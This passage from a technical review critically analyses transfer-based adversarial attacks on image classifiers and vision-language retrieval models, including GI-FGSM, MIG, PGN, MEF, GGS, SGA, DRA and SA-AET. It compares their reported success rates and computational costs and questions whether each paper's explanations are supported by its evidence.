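The large steps are supposed to carry the search past nearby local maxima, so that the stored total reflects a wider area. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, set P to 5, so a ten-step run needs 15 gradient evaluations instead of 10. At the usual decay factor of 1, the trial gradients keep their full weight in the total. They make up five of the six normalised gradients summed for the first real step and five of the fifteen summed for the last.

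GI-FGSM thus uses a second, short path but keeps only its momentum. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, it averages 44.7% over the thirteen models, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Escaping local maxima is only one possible reason for the gain. The five extra gradients also make the signs steadier, which brings more pixel values to their limits. Running the five trial steps at ordinary size would be a useful control.

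### Gradients from darkened images

Integrated gradients come from research on explaining what a network's output depends on. They credit each input value with a share of the output by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image. Momentum integrated gradients (MIG) puts them in place of the ordinary gradient in MI-FGSM. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, give the formula for the current image xₜ = x + δₜ and baseline b:

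IGᵢ = (xₜ,ᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f( b + a · (xₜ − b) ) / ∂xᵢ da

Here f is the surrogate's output for the correct class, which the attack tries to lower. In practice, the attacker replaces the integral with an average over a few points on the line.

With a black baseline, the points at which MIG averages gradients are darkened copies of the current image. SIM, one of the augmentation attacks, also averages gradients over darkened copies. The factor in front of MIG's integral is positive and changes little during a run, so it has little effect on the signs. MIG and SIM are therefore almost the same calculation. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, both have an average success rate of 47.9%, and their rates differ by at most 1.2 points on each of the thirteen models. The benchmark still lists MIG under gradient-based attacks and SIM under input transformations.

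Ren and colleagues suspected that a single line was too fragile, since it might cross a region where the network's output bends sharply, so they tried several baselines at once. With arbitrary baselines, average success fell from 50.8% to 13.6%, and success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 18.6%. This happened because xₜ,ᵢ − bᵢ is negative wherever the baseline is brighter than the image, which reverses the gradient's sign and makes the attack push that pixel value the wrong way.

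They therefore required baselines that are nowhere brighter than the current image. To make one, the attacker sorts the values in each colour channel, splits the sorted list at a random point, and replaces every value with the lowest in its part. The final attack, MuMoDIG (multiple monotonic diversified integrated gradients), also transforms the image at random before drawing the lines. The table shows the main stages, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and averages over the other models and the defences.

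| Version | Gradients per step | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MIG, black baseline, six points | 6 | 50.8 |
| One random dark baseline, six points | 6 | 53.0 |
| Six random dark baselines, six points each | 36 | 56.4 |
| MuMoDIG | 7 | 73.9 |

MuMoDIG computes one gradient for the original image and one for each of six randomly transformed copies, which are either resized and padded or given an affine change. It gains 17.5 points over the version with six baselines while computing a fifth as many gradients. Most of that improvement seems to come from ordinary augmentation.

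Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MuMoDIG fooled a ViT 21.9% of the time when they ran it without transformations and with 20 points on the line. The full version in Wang and colleagues' benchmark fooled a ViT 45.4% of the time from the same type of surrogate. The two setups seem comparable, because PGN, another attack that both groups tested, scored similarly in each, at 47.7% and 50.1%.

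### Integration path and optimisation path

Ren and colleagues computed the gradient at ten points along one straight integration path and found that gradients at neighbouring points had very high cosine similarity. They concluded that summing such similar gradients adds little new information and can do little to reduce overfitting, so they added the transformations.

They then varied the number of points per line, the number of baselines and the number of transformed copies one at a time, keeping the other two at one. The table shows the average success rate on seven target models, in per cent.

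| What they increased | 1 | 6 | 12 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the line | 59.2 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| Baselines | 59.2 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Transformed copies | 59.2 | 74.2 | 77.2 | 82.8 |

Increasing the number of points from six to fifty adds 1.1 percentage points, while the same increase in transformed copies adds 8.6. Similar samples add little because their errors are correlated. If the errors of n gradients have pairwise correlation c, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n times that of a single gradient. With c = 0.9, a value chosen for illustration, averaging ten gradients leaves 91% of the variance, about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones would.

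The integration path is different from the attack's optimisation path. An integration path belongs to a single step and joins a black or darkened image to the current one. Most of its points lie far outside the budget, and the perturbation moves along the optimisation path, never along the integration path. Ren and colleagues' comparison concerns the integration path, so it does not show whether gradients at successive steps of the attack are similar.

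They may resemble one another less closely. Networks are fairly insensitive to darkening, whereas the attack chooses its steps to change the output. Jiang and Chen found that random noise of at most 1/255 lowered the average cosine to about 0.64 on an ordinary ResNet-50. A single attack step is usually larger than that noise, changing each pixel value by 1.6/255.

Yun and colleagues found that attacks with more similar successive gradients tended to transfer better, and Dong and colleagues credited momentum with steadying the path, so similarity is not always a fault. Gradients may be similar because they all reflect a quirk of the surrogate, or because they all reflect a weakness that the targets also have. The finding that does carry over is that repeated samples of one kind soon stop helping. The cosines don't show whether a run of the attack is stuck.

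### Penalising steepness

On another view, a maximum can be high and still transfer badly because it is sharp. The target's loss surface differs slightly from the surrogate's, so a narrow peak on one may miss the corresponding peak on the other. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), the method of Qin and colleagues, searches for flat maxima by testing the worst nearby point. The penalising gradient norm attack (PGN) looks at steepness directly:

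maximise over δ: J(x + δ, y) − λ · ‖∇ₓJ(x + δ, y)‖

Computing the gradient of the penalty exactly would require second derivatives. PGN estimates it from the difference between two ordinary gradients. Let g be the gradient at a point z, and g* the gradient a small distance r downhill from z, at z − r · g/‖g‖. The gradient of the penalised objective is then approximately

g − (λ/r) · (g − g*) = (1 − β) · g + β · g*, where β = λ/r

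PGN does this at N random points around the current image and averages the results. Zhang and colleagues used 20 points within 3ε of the image and set β = 0.5. With these settings, each step takes 40 gradients, and the penalised direction is their average.

Maximin expected flatness (MEF) is closer to RAP. In outline, it maximises the average, over random points near the current image, of the lowest loss in a small area around each point:

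maximise over δ: the average over ν of min over κ of J(x + δ + ν + κ, y)

Solving the inner minimisation again for every point would take a lot of computation, so MEF reuses old gradients. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The attacker draws N random points, shifts each one along a direction stored from that sample's earlier gradients, and computes one gradient at each shifted point. The attacker then updates the momentum with the average of the normalised gradients. With 20 samples, each step takes 20 gradients, half as many as PGN.

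The table gives these attacks' percentage scores in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The numbers of gradient evaluations follow from the settings in the papers by Ren and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, and may differ from those in the benchmark.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations in ten steps | Average, all 13 models | Average without the surrogate | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3 | 33.1 | 14.5 |
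| GI-FGSM | 15 | 44.7 | 40.1 | 18.9 |
| MIG | 60 | 47.9 | 43.6 | 24.8 |
| MuMoDIG | 70 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 45.4 |
| PGN | 400 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 50.1 |
| MEF | 200 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 68.4 |

Random resizing with momentum averages 49.6% in the same benchmark using 10 gradient evaluations, so it beats GI-FGSM and MIG with less computation. PGN and MEF score far higher, and Wang and colleagues conclude that flat maxima tend to improve transfer.

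Other entries in the same benchmark suggest that PGN's penalty contributes little. GNP penalises the gradient norm at the current image, without PGN's random neighbours, and averages 43.6%. GRA averages gradients over random neighbours, without the penalty, and reaches 67.9%. PGN does both and is only 2.7 points ahead of GRA. GRA also shrinks the step for pixels whose update keeps changing sign, which may also affect the comparison. Averaging over neighbours favours flat maxima, but it also removes noise from the gradient, and these scores don't show how much each effect contributes.

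MEF outperforms PGN in some tests but not in others. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier version of MEF, also with 20 samples, and it trailed PGN on most targets. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT, it scored 40.9% and PGN scored 47.7%. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MEF leads by 18.3 points on ViT, and Tao and colleagues report a lead of similar size. The version of MEF or its settings may explain the difference.

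### Flat in the wrong place

Zhang and colleagues accept that flatness matters but argue that attacks can settle for a misleading kind. They define two measures over all changes ν of size at most ξ. RAP tries to keep Ψ₀ small, and PGN tries to keep Ψ₁ small:

Ψ₀(δ) = J(x + δ) − min over ν of J(x + δ + ν)

Ψ₁(δ) = ξ · max over ν of ‖∇ₓJ(x + δ + ν)‖

In their account, RAP gets trapped if its radius or search steps are too small, while PGN can settle on a flat patch with sharp drops close by, which they call "deceptive flatness". The definitions mostly rule this out, however. If Euclidean length measures both the radius and the slope, the loss within radius ξ cannot fall by more than ξ times the steepest slope there, so Ψ₀ is never larger than Ψ₁. A point with a truly small Ψ₁ therefore has no sharp drop inside the radius. If PGN does settle on such a patch, the drop must lie outside the radius,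 or PGN's random samples must have missed it.

Their remedy, the adversarial flatness attack (AFA), computes four gradients around each of 20 samples. The gradient g₀ comes from the sample itself, g₁ from a point slightly downhill, and g₂ and g₃ from two further points that probe how the slope changes. AFA climbs in the direction

g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + λ · [ β · (g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β) · (g₃ − g₂) ]

The bracket holds the flatness terms. An earlier version that used only g₀ and the bracket transferred much worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the combined gradient changing sign late in the run. But they set the weight λ to half the step size, about 0.003 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. At that weight, AFA is close to a plain average of 80 gradients per step, twice as many as PGN uses.

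AFA transfers better than PGN. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, it succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 90.5% for PGN, though from ResNet-50 to ViT it led by only one percentage point. But these gains aren't evidence of deceptive flatness, because the terms designed to avoid it have almost no weight.

The direct evidence is a sketch and plots of the surrogate's loss along two random directions around the adversarial versions of a few images. Such plots can easily miss a sharp drop, because in a space of 268,203 pixel values a random direction is typically almost perpendicular to any particular steep one (a cosine of about 0.002). Zhang and colleagues infer the problem from the plots and from weaker transfer. They did not locate a deceptive region or test whether any attack had reached a local maximum.

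### High and narrow, or low and wide

Neighbour sampling may also lower the loss an attack reaches on the surrogate. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that MI-FGSM explores too little and ends on high, narrow peaks, while PGN explores so widely that it ends on flat but lower ones.

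They come closest to measuring a maximum. For several attacks, they added random noise of increasing strength to 32 finished adversarial examples and plotted the average loss on the surrogate and other models. The centre of each curve shows the loss the attack reached, and the drop on either side shows the sharpness. The plots support the contrast between MI-FGSM and PGN, but they do not establish that either attack stopped at a local maximum, because a small, well-chosen change might still have raised the loss.

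Targeted attacks give clearer evidence that PGN often fails on the surrogate. After ten steps with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM produced the chosen class on that model 98.1% of the time and PGN only 49.5%. On the eight other models, MI-FGSM almost never succeeded, while PGN averaged 1.5%. MI-FGSM transfers poorly because its images overfit the surrogate, but PGN also has a search problem, since about half of its images fail even on the model that supplied the gradients.

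Gradient-guided sampling (GGS) tries to keep the wide search without losing height. Ordinary random sampling draws every neighbour independently. GGS chooses the i-th neighbour using the gradient g̃ᵢ₋₁ that it found at the previous one:

x̂ᵢ = x + δₜ + |p| · sign(g̃ᵢ₋₁)

Each pixel value moves in the direction set by the previous gradient, by a random amount of up to 2ε given by its entry in p. GGS computes 20 such gradients per step and uses their sum to update the momentum.

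Niu and colleagues also tried guiding each sample by the sum of all earlier gradients in the step. The table shows average untargeted success from ResNet-50. The MI-FGSM average comes from the individual results in the same paper.

| Sampling rule | ResNet-50 itself | Eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| None (MI-FGSM) | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| Independent random samples | 97.3 | 63.7 |
| Guided by the total of earlier gradients | 97.5 | 58.8 |
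| Guided by the previous gradient (GGS) | 99.3 | 79.9 |

Independent random sampling alone accounts for 35 points of the 51-point gap between MI-FGSM and GGS. When the total of earlier gradients guided the samples, later gradients became very similar to their average and transfer fell. GGS kept this similarity low. This parallels Ren and colleagues' finding, though here the samples lie around the current image. The result still concerns variety within a step, because every sample belongs to the same optimisation path.

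GGS also combines well with augmentation. Diverse inputs averaged 51.3% over all nine models including the surrogate, GGS averaged 82.1%, and the combination reached 90.1%. The gain from combining them suggests that neighbour sampling and random resizing are not interchangeable.

### Steps that do not settle

Tao and colleagues put the blame on the sign function. They attacked Inception-v3 from ResNet-50 and found that I-FGSM's success fell from 37.1% with two iterations to 15.5% with twenty. To explain this, they rewrote the sign step as an ordinary gradient step with its own step size for each pixel value:

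α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

The effective step size is α/|gᵢ|, which grows without limit as the slope gᵢ approaches zero. Near a maximum, where the steps ought to shrink, the pixel value keeps jumping back and forth across it. Momentum smooths the jumps but doesn't make them smaller. On this account, the attack fails to settle at a maximum rather than getting stuck in one.

Their remedy never lets the multiplier for a pixel value grow. Let mₜ₊₁ be the momentum after step t. With d₀ = 1, the attack uses

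dₜ,ᵢ = min( 1/|mₜ₊₁,ᵢ|, dₜ₋₁,ᵢ )

δₜ₊₁ = Clip( δₜ + αₜ · dₜ · mₜ₊₁ )

Tao and colleagues prove that, for a concave loss, the average of all the images along the path approaches the surrogate's maximum at a rate of 1/√T. The proof requires αₜ to shrink in proportion to 1/√t, but the experiments keep it constant. A network's loss is also not concave in general, even within the budget. More fundamentally, the theorem guarantees a better maximum on the surrogate, which does not help an attack that overfits to the surrogate.

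Results with the new steps are mixed. They raised MI-FGSM's success from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16 but only from 12.5% to 13.4% on ViT. When Tao and colleagues added them to MEF, success rose slightly on the convolutional targets but fell from 65.3% to 58.7% on ViT. The constant αₜ was two to four times the usual step, so some of the gain may come from a larger total perturbation. A comparison with MI-FGSM using an equally enlarged step would test this.

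Qin and colleagues' longer runs also count against the explanation. For the same pair of models, I-FGSM's success rose from 25.9% after 10 steps to 35.5% after 100, with a constant step size of 2. If Tao and colleagues used the customary step size of ε/T, their runs with more iterations took smaller steps. A pixel value that kept changing direction would then end further from its limit, making the total perturbation smaller. That could cause much of the decline even if convergence played no part.

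Tao and colleagues measured success rates, the effective step size of a randomly chosen pixel value, and loss on the surrogate and one target over the run. The loss curves are direct evidence of overfitting, but they do not show whether the final perturbation is a local maximum.

### Drift away from natural images

In their paper on data manifolds, Liu and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the path drifting away from natural images into regions where networks may disagree. They try to limit this drift with an anchoring operator, which processes the current image before it goes to the surrogate. The default operator shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again. This resembles the resizing in diverse inputs but is not random.

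The attacker also optimises the starting perturbation, adjusting it over three preliminary rounds to raise the loss on three slightly altered copies of the surrogate. These copies are made by fine-tuning the surrogate and adding random noise to its weights. An ordinary ten-step attack then starts from the optimised perturbation. The table shows average success on twelve targets with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, using projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.03, about half the usual size.

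| Attack | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 15.2 |
| With anchoring only | 20.2 |
| With the optimised start only | 20.0 |
| With both | 28.6 |

The improvement is substantial, but tests of other operators fit the theory poorly. If anchoring works by bringing the image closer to natural ones, a network trained to remove noise from photographs should do better than crude resizing. Combined with the optimised start, such a network reached only 21.3%, compared with 28.6% for resizing. Reducing the number of brightness levels, which has little to do with natural images, also reached 28.6%. Two image-generating diffusion models did best, at 32.7% and 33.1%, which fits the theory, but a third reached only 25.4%.

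Liu and colleagues support their claim of drift with loss surfaces and measurements of how far the attack moves the internal features of the surrogate and target models. With anchoring, the two feature shifts rise together more consistently. This is evidence of less overfitting, but the feature shifts don't measure distance to natural images, and the loss plots don't test for a local maximum.

The optimised start is more relevant to the limits of a single optimisation path. Without any anchoring, it raised average success by 4.8 points, so a run from the clean image does not find the best perturbation available to the attack. But the preliminary rounds also use three altered copies of the surrogate and add 18 gradient evaluations to the usual ten, so the gain may not come from the start alone. Isolating the effect of the start would require running the ordinary attack from the clean image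 with the same altered copies and the same number of gradient evaluations.

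## Vision-language attacks that sample between the clean and the current image

In *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on models that match images with text instead of sorting them into classes. They argued that augmentation around a single path is not enough, because an attack that augments only the current adversarial image overfits its surrogate. They proposed also taking gradients at points closer to the clean image.

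### Matching images with captions

A vision-language pre-training model learns from many image-text pairs. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. Training brings the embeddings of matching pairs close together. Most experiments use the same four models. CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN keep the two encoders separate and use a vision transformer and a ResNet-101, respectively, as the image encoder. ALBEF and TCL add a network that combines the two embeddings. They share an architecture and differ only in their training objectives.

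The usual test is image-text retrieval. In text retrieval, the model receives an image and ranks all the captions by how well they fit it. In image retrieval, it receives a caption and ranks all the images. CLIP ranks by embedding similarity, while ALBEF and TCL use similarity only to pick a shortlist, which the combining network then ranks. The standard test collection has 1,000 photographs from the Flickr30K dataset, with about five captions each.

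The 2026 paper on these attacks, *On Success and Simplicity* (not the targeted-attack paper with the same main title mentioned earlier), defines success at rank k, or R@k, as the share of originally correct matches that drop out of the top k results after the attack. R@1 is the most lenient measure, because the correct match only has to lose first place. The figures below are for text retrieval at R@1 unless stated otherwise.

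### Five sizes of the current image

The attack that Gao and colleagues criticised is the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, designed to improve transfer between such models. It alters both the image and its captions, in three stages:

1. Replace one word in each caption so that the caption's embedding moves away from that of the clean image.
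2. Perturb the image in ten steps so that it moves away from all the altered captions.
3. Go back to the original captions and choose the replacement words again, this time to move the captions away from the adversarial image.

Augmentation comes in at the second stage. At each step, the attacker resizes the current image to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times its size and adds a little random noise to each copy. Let rⱼ stand for the j-th of these operations, and let J be the negative similarity between an image and the altered captions c′, so that a higher J means a worse match. One step is then

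δₜ₊₁ = Clip( δₜ + α · sign( Σⱼ ∇ₓJ(rⱼ(x + δₜ), c′) ) )

This is parallel augmentation with five gradient evaluations per step, all at the same perturbation.

Lu and colleagues gave an explanation for poor transfer that doesn't involve optimisation paths. An image has several correct captions, and an attack that pushes it away from only one may leave it close to another. An older attack, Co-Attack, uses one caption at a time. Of its images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF, 50.5% still matched one of the other captions on TCL. With SGA, which uses all the captions, the figure fell to 28.9%. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, adding the random resizing of diverse inputs to Co-Attack raised its success on TCL from 15.2% to 22.2%, while SGA reached 45.4%.

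### The gap between surrogate and target

Gao and colleagues ran SGA on ALBEF with and without the resized copies, using a larger budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. The table gives their results in per cent. The last column, from the same paper, gives results for BERT-Attack, which changes one word per caption and leaves the image alone.

| Model | SGA without resized copies | SGA with resized copies | One changed word only |
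|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (surrogate) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 11.57 |
| TCL | 70.07 | 87.88 | 12.64 |
| CLIP-ViT | 30.55 | 36.69 | 29.33 |
| CLIP-CNN | 32.31 | 39.59 | 32.69 |

The resized copies helped on every target, by 6.1 to 17.8 points. Gao and colleagues attributed the remaining gap between the targets and the surrogate mainly to SGA augmenting only around the current adversarial image. In their view, this makes the attack rely too heavily on its own trajectory and so overfit the surrogate.

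The gap alone does not support that inference. SGA's success rates on TCL and CLIP-ViT differ by 51 points, although both come from the same adversarial images and therefore the same paths. TCL shares ALBEF's architecture and CLIP-ViT does not, which is enough to explain a large difference. The pattern persists with a much stronger attack in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), where images made on CLIP-ViT succeeded 83.5% of the time on CLIP-CNN and 32.0% on ALBEF. Showing that the path is responsible would require keeping the surrogate, budget and targets fixed and finding that a different path does better.

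The last column of the table shows that, on both CLIP models, changing one word works about as well as the whole attack without resized copies. The image perturbation evidently contributed very little there, although success rates do not simply add up and SGA may choose different words. Some of the apparent overfitting may therefore reflect how little the image affects the result.

(Experimenters also have to shrink images made on ALBEF, from 384 × 384 pixels to 224 × 224, before showing them to CLIP. An attack that practises on resized copies is better prepared for this. But the copies helped most on TCL, which takes images of the same size as ALBEF, so this cannot be the main reason they work.)

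### Sampling in a triangle

The remedy that Gao and colleagues proposed, which later papers call DRA (for diverse region attack), keeps SGA's three stages. After an ordinary first step, it changes where the attacker takes the gradient. Write xₜ for the current image x + δₜ. The clean image x, the previous image xₜ₋₁ and the current image xₜ are the corners of a triangle, and any point in it has the form

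e = a · x + b · xₜ₋₁ + c · xₜ, with a + b + c = 1 and no weight negative

Each step then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw five points e₁, …, e₅ from the triangle.
2. Compute the gradient at each point and turn it into a trial step, pₖ = α · sign(∇J(eₖ)).
3. Add each trial step separately to the current image, and keep the point whose step most separates the image from the text on the surrogate.
4. Resize that point to SGA's five sizes, add up the five gradients, and apply the resulting sign step to the current image.

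The attacker thus measures gradients at one image and uses them to move another. Gao and colleagues call the triangle the "intersection region" of the trajectory. They chose the clean image as a corner because it does not depend on the surrogate, but the gradient the attacker uses there does, since it is computed on the surrogate.

In terms of perturbations, the formula becomes

e = x + b · δₜ₋₁ + c · δₜ

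The clean image contributes no perturbation, so giving it weight only shrinks the perturbation the run has built up. The triangle's other two corners are one step apart, which is at most 2/255 at any pixel value, while the distance back to the clean image can be 8/255. The triangle is therefore narrow and lies along the line from the clean image to the current one, in a space that for ALBEF has 442,368 pixel values. All its corners belong to the same run, apart from random noise at the start, so sampling in it cannot reach a perturbation a different run would have found. Ren and colleagues found very similar gradients along MIG's straight integration path, but nobody has reported the same measurement for the triangle.

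Gao and colleagues found that, on average, the chosen points usually gave the current image a weight above 60% and never above 85%, the previous image between 5% and 25%, and the clean image between 5% and 15%. A point with weights of 75% for the current image, 15% for the previous one and 10% for the clean one differs from the current image by at most 0.1 × 8 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.1 at any pixel value, on the scale of 0 to 255. The random noise that SGA already adds has a standard deviation of about 13 on that scale, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the calculation, as they usually do. The comparison is not exact, because a shift along the attack's direction affects a network more than random noise of the same size, but DRA's typical sample is still close to the image that SGA would have used.

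The selection in step 3 may be part of the reason. If the five points were spread evenly over the triangle, each corner would have an average weight of one third. But the rule keeps whichever point gives the largest immediate gain on the surrogate, even though the attack is meant to rely less on it.

### Images or words?

With ALBEF as surrogate, DRA raised success on TCL from 87.9% to 91.6%, on CLIP-ViT from 36.7% to 46.3%, and on CLIP-CNN from 39.6% to 49.6%. But DRA also changes SGA's last stage. It moves the captions away from all three corners of the last triangle, with a weight of 0.6 on the clean image and 0.2 on each of the other two, whereas SGA moves them away from the final adversarial image alone.

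Gao and colleagues removed the two changes one at a time. DRA's success fell more on TCL without the triangle sampling, and more on the CLIP models without the new text stage. They also varied the weights given to the images when choosing a word. With a weight of 0.2 on the clean image and 0.4 on each of the adversarial images, DRA's success was 42.0% on CLIP-ViT and 45.3% on CLIP-CNN. The final weights added about 4 points to each, compared with 1.3 on TCL. Close to half of DRA's advantage over SGA on the CLIP models therefore depends on how the attacker weights the images when choosing a word, which happens after the image's path has ended.

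Gao and colleagues tried sampling three to seven points, and the number made little difference. Success on TCL was 90.6% with three, 91.6% with five and 89.9% with seven, and on CLIP-ViT it stayed between 45.4% and 46.3%. Differences this small could be chance with 1,000 images. If variety within the triangle were what mattered, more points should help at least a little.

Their one direct measurement of overfitting is information in weights, which estimates how much information a network's weights store. A lower value is supposed to indicate better generalisation. They fed 1,000 adversarial images from successive steps to all four models and averaged the results. For SGA the measure fell at first and then rose sharply, whereas for DRA it stayed low. This result is hard to interpret, because the attack never changes any model's weights, and averaging over the surrogate and the targets hides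 the difference between them that overfitting would produce. A plot of success on the targets at each step would be clearer.

### Moving closer to the clean image

In *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended DRA into an attack called SA-AET. They renamed the region the "adversarial evolution triangle" and divided it into six parts according to which corner is nearest and which is second nearest. They then ran the attack with ALBEF as the surrogate model, sampling from one part at a time.

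Sampling from the part of the triangle nearest the clean image, and next nearest the previous image, gave the best transfer, better than sampling from the whole triangle. SA-AET therefore requires a > b > c, where a, b and c are the weights on the clean, previous and current images. If the points are spread evenly over this part, the weights average about 61%, 28% and 11%, so a typical sample carries only about two-fifths of the full perturbation. DRA's selection rule had favoured points near the current image, which carried 85% to 95% of the perturbation, although points near the clean image transfer better.

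This is the best evidence that gradients near the clean image help. It would also fit the account of Liu and colleagues, in which networks agree more closely near natural images. But distance from the clean image does not explain the whole ranking. The worst part was the one nearest the previous image, with the current image second nearest. The part nearest the current image, with the previous image second nearest, is just as far from the clean image but did better, even though the current and previous images are only one step apart.

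SA-AET also changes the loss. Jia and colleagues collect a set of captions, compute their embeddings, and use a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions that span them. They then project image and text embeddings onto those directions before comparing them, in order to discard features of the image that have no counterpart in text. The captions are a random 40% of the test set's own, about 2,000 for Flickr30K. (Embeddings usually have several hundred dimensions. If 2,000 captions span all of them, the projection as the paper writes it leaves every embedding unchanged, so its effect must depend on a detail that the formula does not show, such as dropping weak directions.)

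Adding this projection to DRA separates the projection's effect from that of the new sampling region. The table shows success rates for attacks generated on ALBEF with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Target | SGA | DRA | DRA with projection | SA-AET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 87.88 | 91.57 | 94.84 | 96.42 |
| CLIP-ViT | 36.69 | 46.26 | 49.08 | 55.58 |
| CLIP-CNN | 39.59 | 49.55 | 53.51 | 57.22 |

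If the sampling region is the only remaining difference between the last two columns, moving it towards the clean image added 1.6, 6.5 and 3.7 points. With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, SA-AET reached 36.6% on ALBEF, compared with 27.8% for DRA and 22.4% for SGA.

Image captioning shows the effect of the image perturbation more clearly, because the captioning model receives no text that the attacker could alter. Both papers made adversarial images on ALBEF and captioned them with another model, BLIP. BLIP's score for agreement with human captions (CIDEr) was 133.3 on clean images, 91.4 after SGA, 88.3 after DRA and 65.7 after SA-AET. DRA lowered the score only slightly more than SGA did, which fits the small displacement of DRA's samples. SA-AET lowered it far more, but this test does not separate the effect of its projection from that of its sampling.

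### A theorem that favours the clean image too much

Jia and colleagues support the triangle with a theorem about interactions. Two pixels interact when the effect of changing one depends on the change to the other, and earlier work had found that perturbations with weaker interactions tend to transfer better. Let g be the gradient at the clean image and H the matrix of second derivatives there. Let A be the average of gᵢ · gⱼ · Hᵢⱼ over pairs of pixel values, and B the average of gᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · (Hg)ⱼ. For ordinary gradient steps, the average interaction after t steps is approximately

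gradients at the current image: A · t² + B · t²(t − 1)

gradients in the triangle: A · t² + B · [ c · t²(t − 1) + b · t(t − 1)(t − 2) ]

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

B · t(t − 1) · (a · t + 2b)

Over all pairs, B is the squared length of Hg divided by the number of pairs, so it cannot be negative. The triangle therefore weakens the interactions, or at least never strengthens them. (These expressions follow the derivation in the paper's appendix. The formula in the theorem itself is different and must be wrong, since it does not reduce to the SGA formula when c = 1.)

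The calculation leaves out the sign function, clipping, resized copies and the selection of points. It also shows that the interaction is weakest when b and c are both zero, which means taking every gradient at the clean image. This is a problem for Jia and colleagues because, with sign steps, that method is FGSM, which nobody would now choose over either attack, so weak interactions are not enough to decide where to sample.

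### The cost of the extra samples

SGA computes five gradients per step, or 50 in ten steps. DRA computes five in its first step and ten in each of the other nine, for a total of 95, plus 45 forward passes to choose among the trial steps. Gao and colleagues report that making an image with DRA takes 2.3 to 2.6 times as long as with SGA. They compare DRA with SGA at its usual setting, so SGA had about half as many gradient evaluations.

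A fair baseline would either give SGA ten copies per step or draw five extra points at random, at the same distance from the current image but not biased towards the clean image. Lu and colleagues had found that transfer peaked with their range of five sizes, so a wider range might not have helped. Other kinds of copy might have helped, and *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) later combined SGA and SA-AET with block shuffling.

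*On Success and Simplicity* reran all three attacks with ALBEF as the source model and a budget of 2/255, both with and without the final text stage. Without that stage, SGA and DRA differ only in how they perturb the image. DRA keeps its extra computation, which makes the comparison more informative than one at equal computation would have been. The table gives success rates in per cent and the running time for the whole test set.

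| Attack | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 45.84 | 32.39 | 35.12 | 3,213 |
| DRA | 48.16 | 36.69 | 39.59 | 6,238 |
| SA-AET | 54.69 | 37.81 | 45.40 | 8,040 |
| SGA, no final text stage | 46.68 | 35.71 | 42.82 | 3,034 |
| DRA, no final text stage | 47.10 | 36.56 | 42.70 | 6,013 |
| SA-AET, no final text stage | 53.00 | 38.18 | 44.17 | 7,755 |

Without the final text stage, DRA led SGA by 0.4 points on TCL and 0.9 on CLIP-ViT, and trailed it by 0.1 on CLIP-CNN. The differences in image retrieval were even smaller. In this setting, sampling from the triangle doubled the running time with practically no improvement. SA-AET kept a lead of 6.3 points on TCL, but only 2.5 and 1.4 on the CLIP models.

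(The row for the full DRA attack needs some caution. Its figures for CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN are identical to those that Gao and colleagues printed for SGA at 8/255, which may be a copying error. The comparison without the final text stage does not use them.)

The same experiment does show overfitting, but in the choice of words. With the final text stage, SGA lowered the average similarity between images and captions on ALBEF from −0.083 to −0.093, so it fitted the surrogate better, but its success on CLIP-ViT fell by 3.3 points. DRA's new weights pull the choice of words back towards the clean image, which probably recovers much of that loss. Leaving out the stage works about as well.

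The single random seed and the small budget limit this result. At 2/255 the triangle is a quarter as long as in the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, which leaves less room for sampling to matter. *On Success and Simplicity* also compared the full attacks on CLIP-ViT with larger budgets. At 8/255, DRA led SGA by 1.9 points, compared with the 9.6 that Gao and colleagues had found, and SA-AET led SGA by 12.3. At 16/255, the leads were 10.1 and 24.3 points. Sampling towards the clean image may therefore help more when the perturbation is large, although these attacks still included the final text stage, and SA-AET also had its projection.

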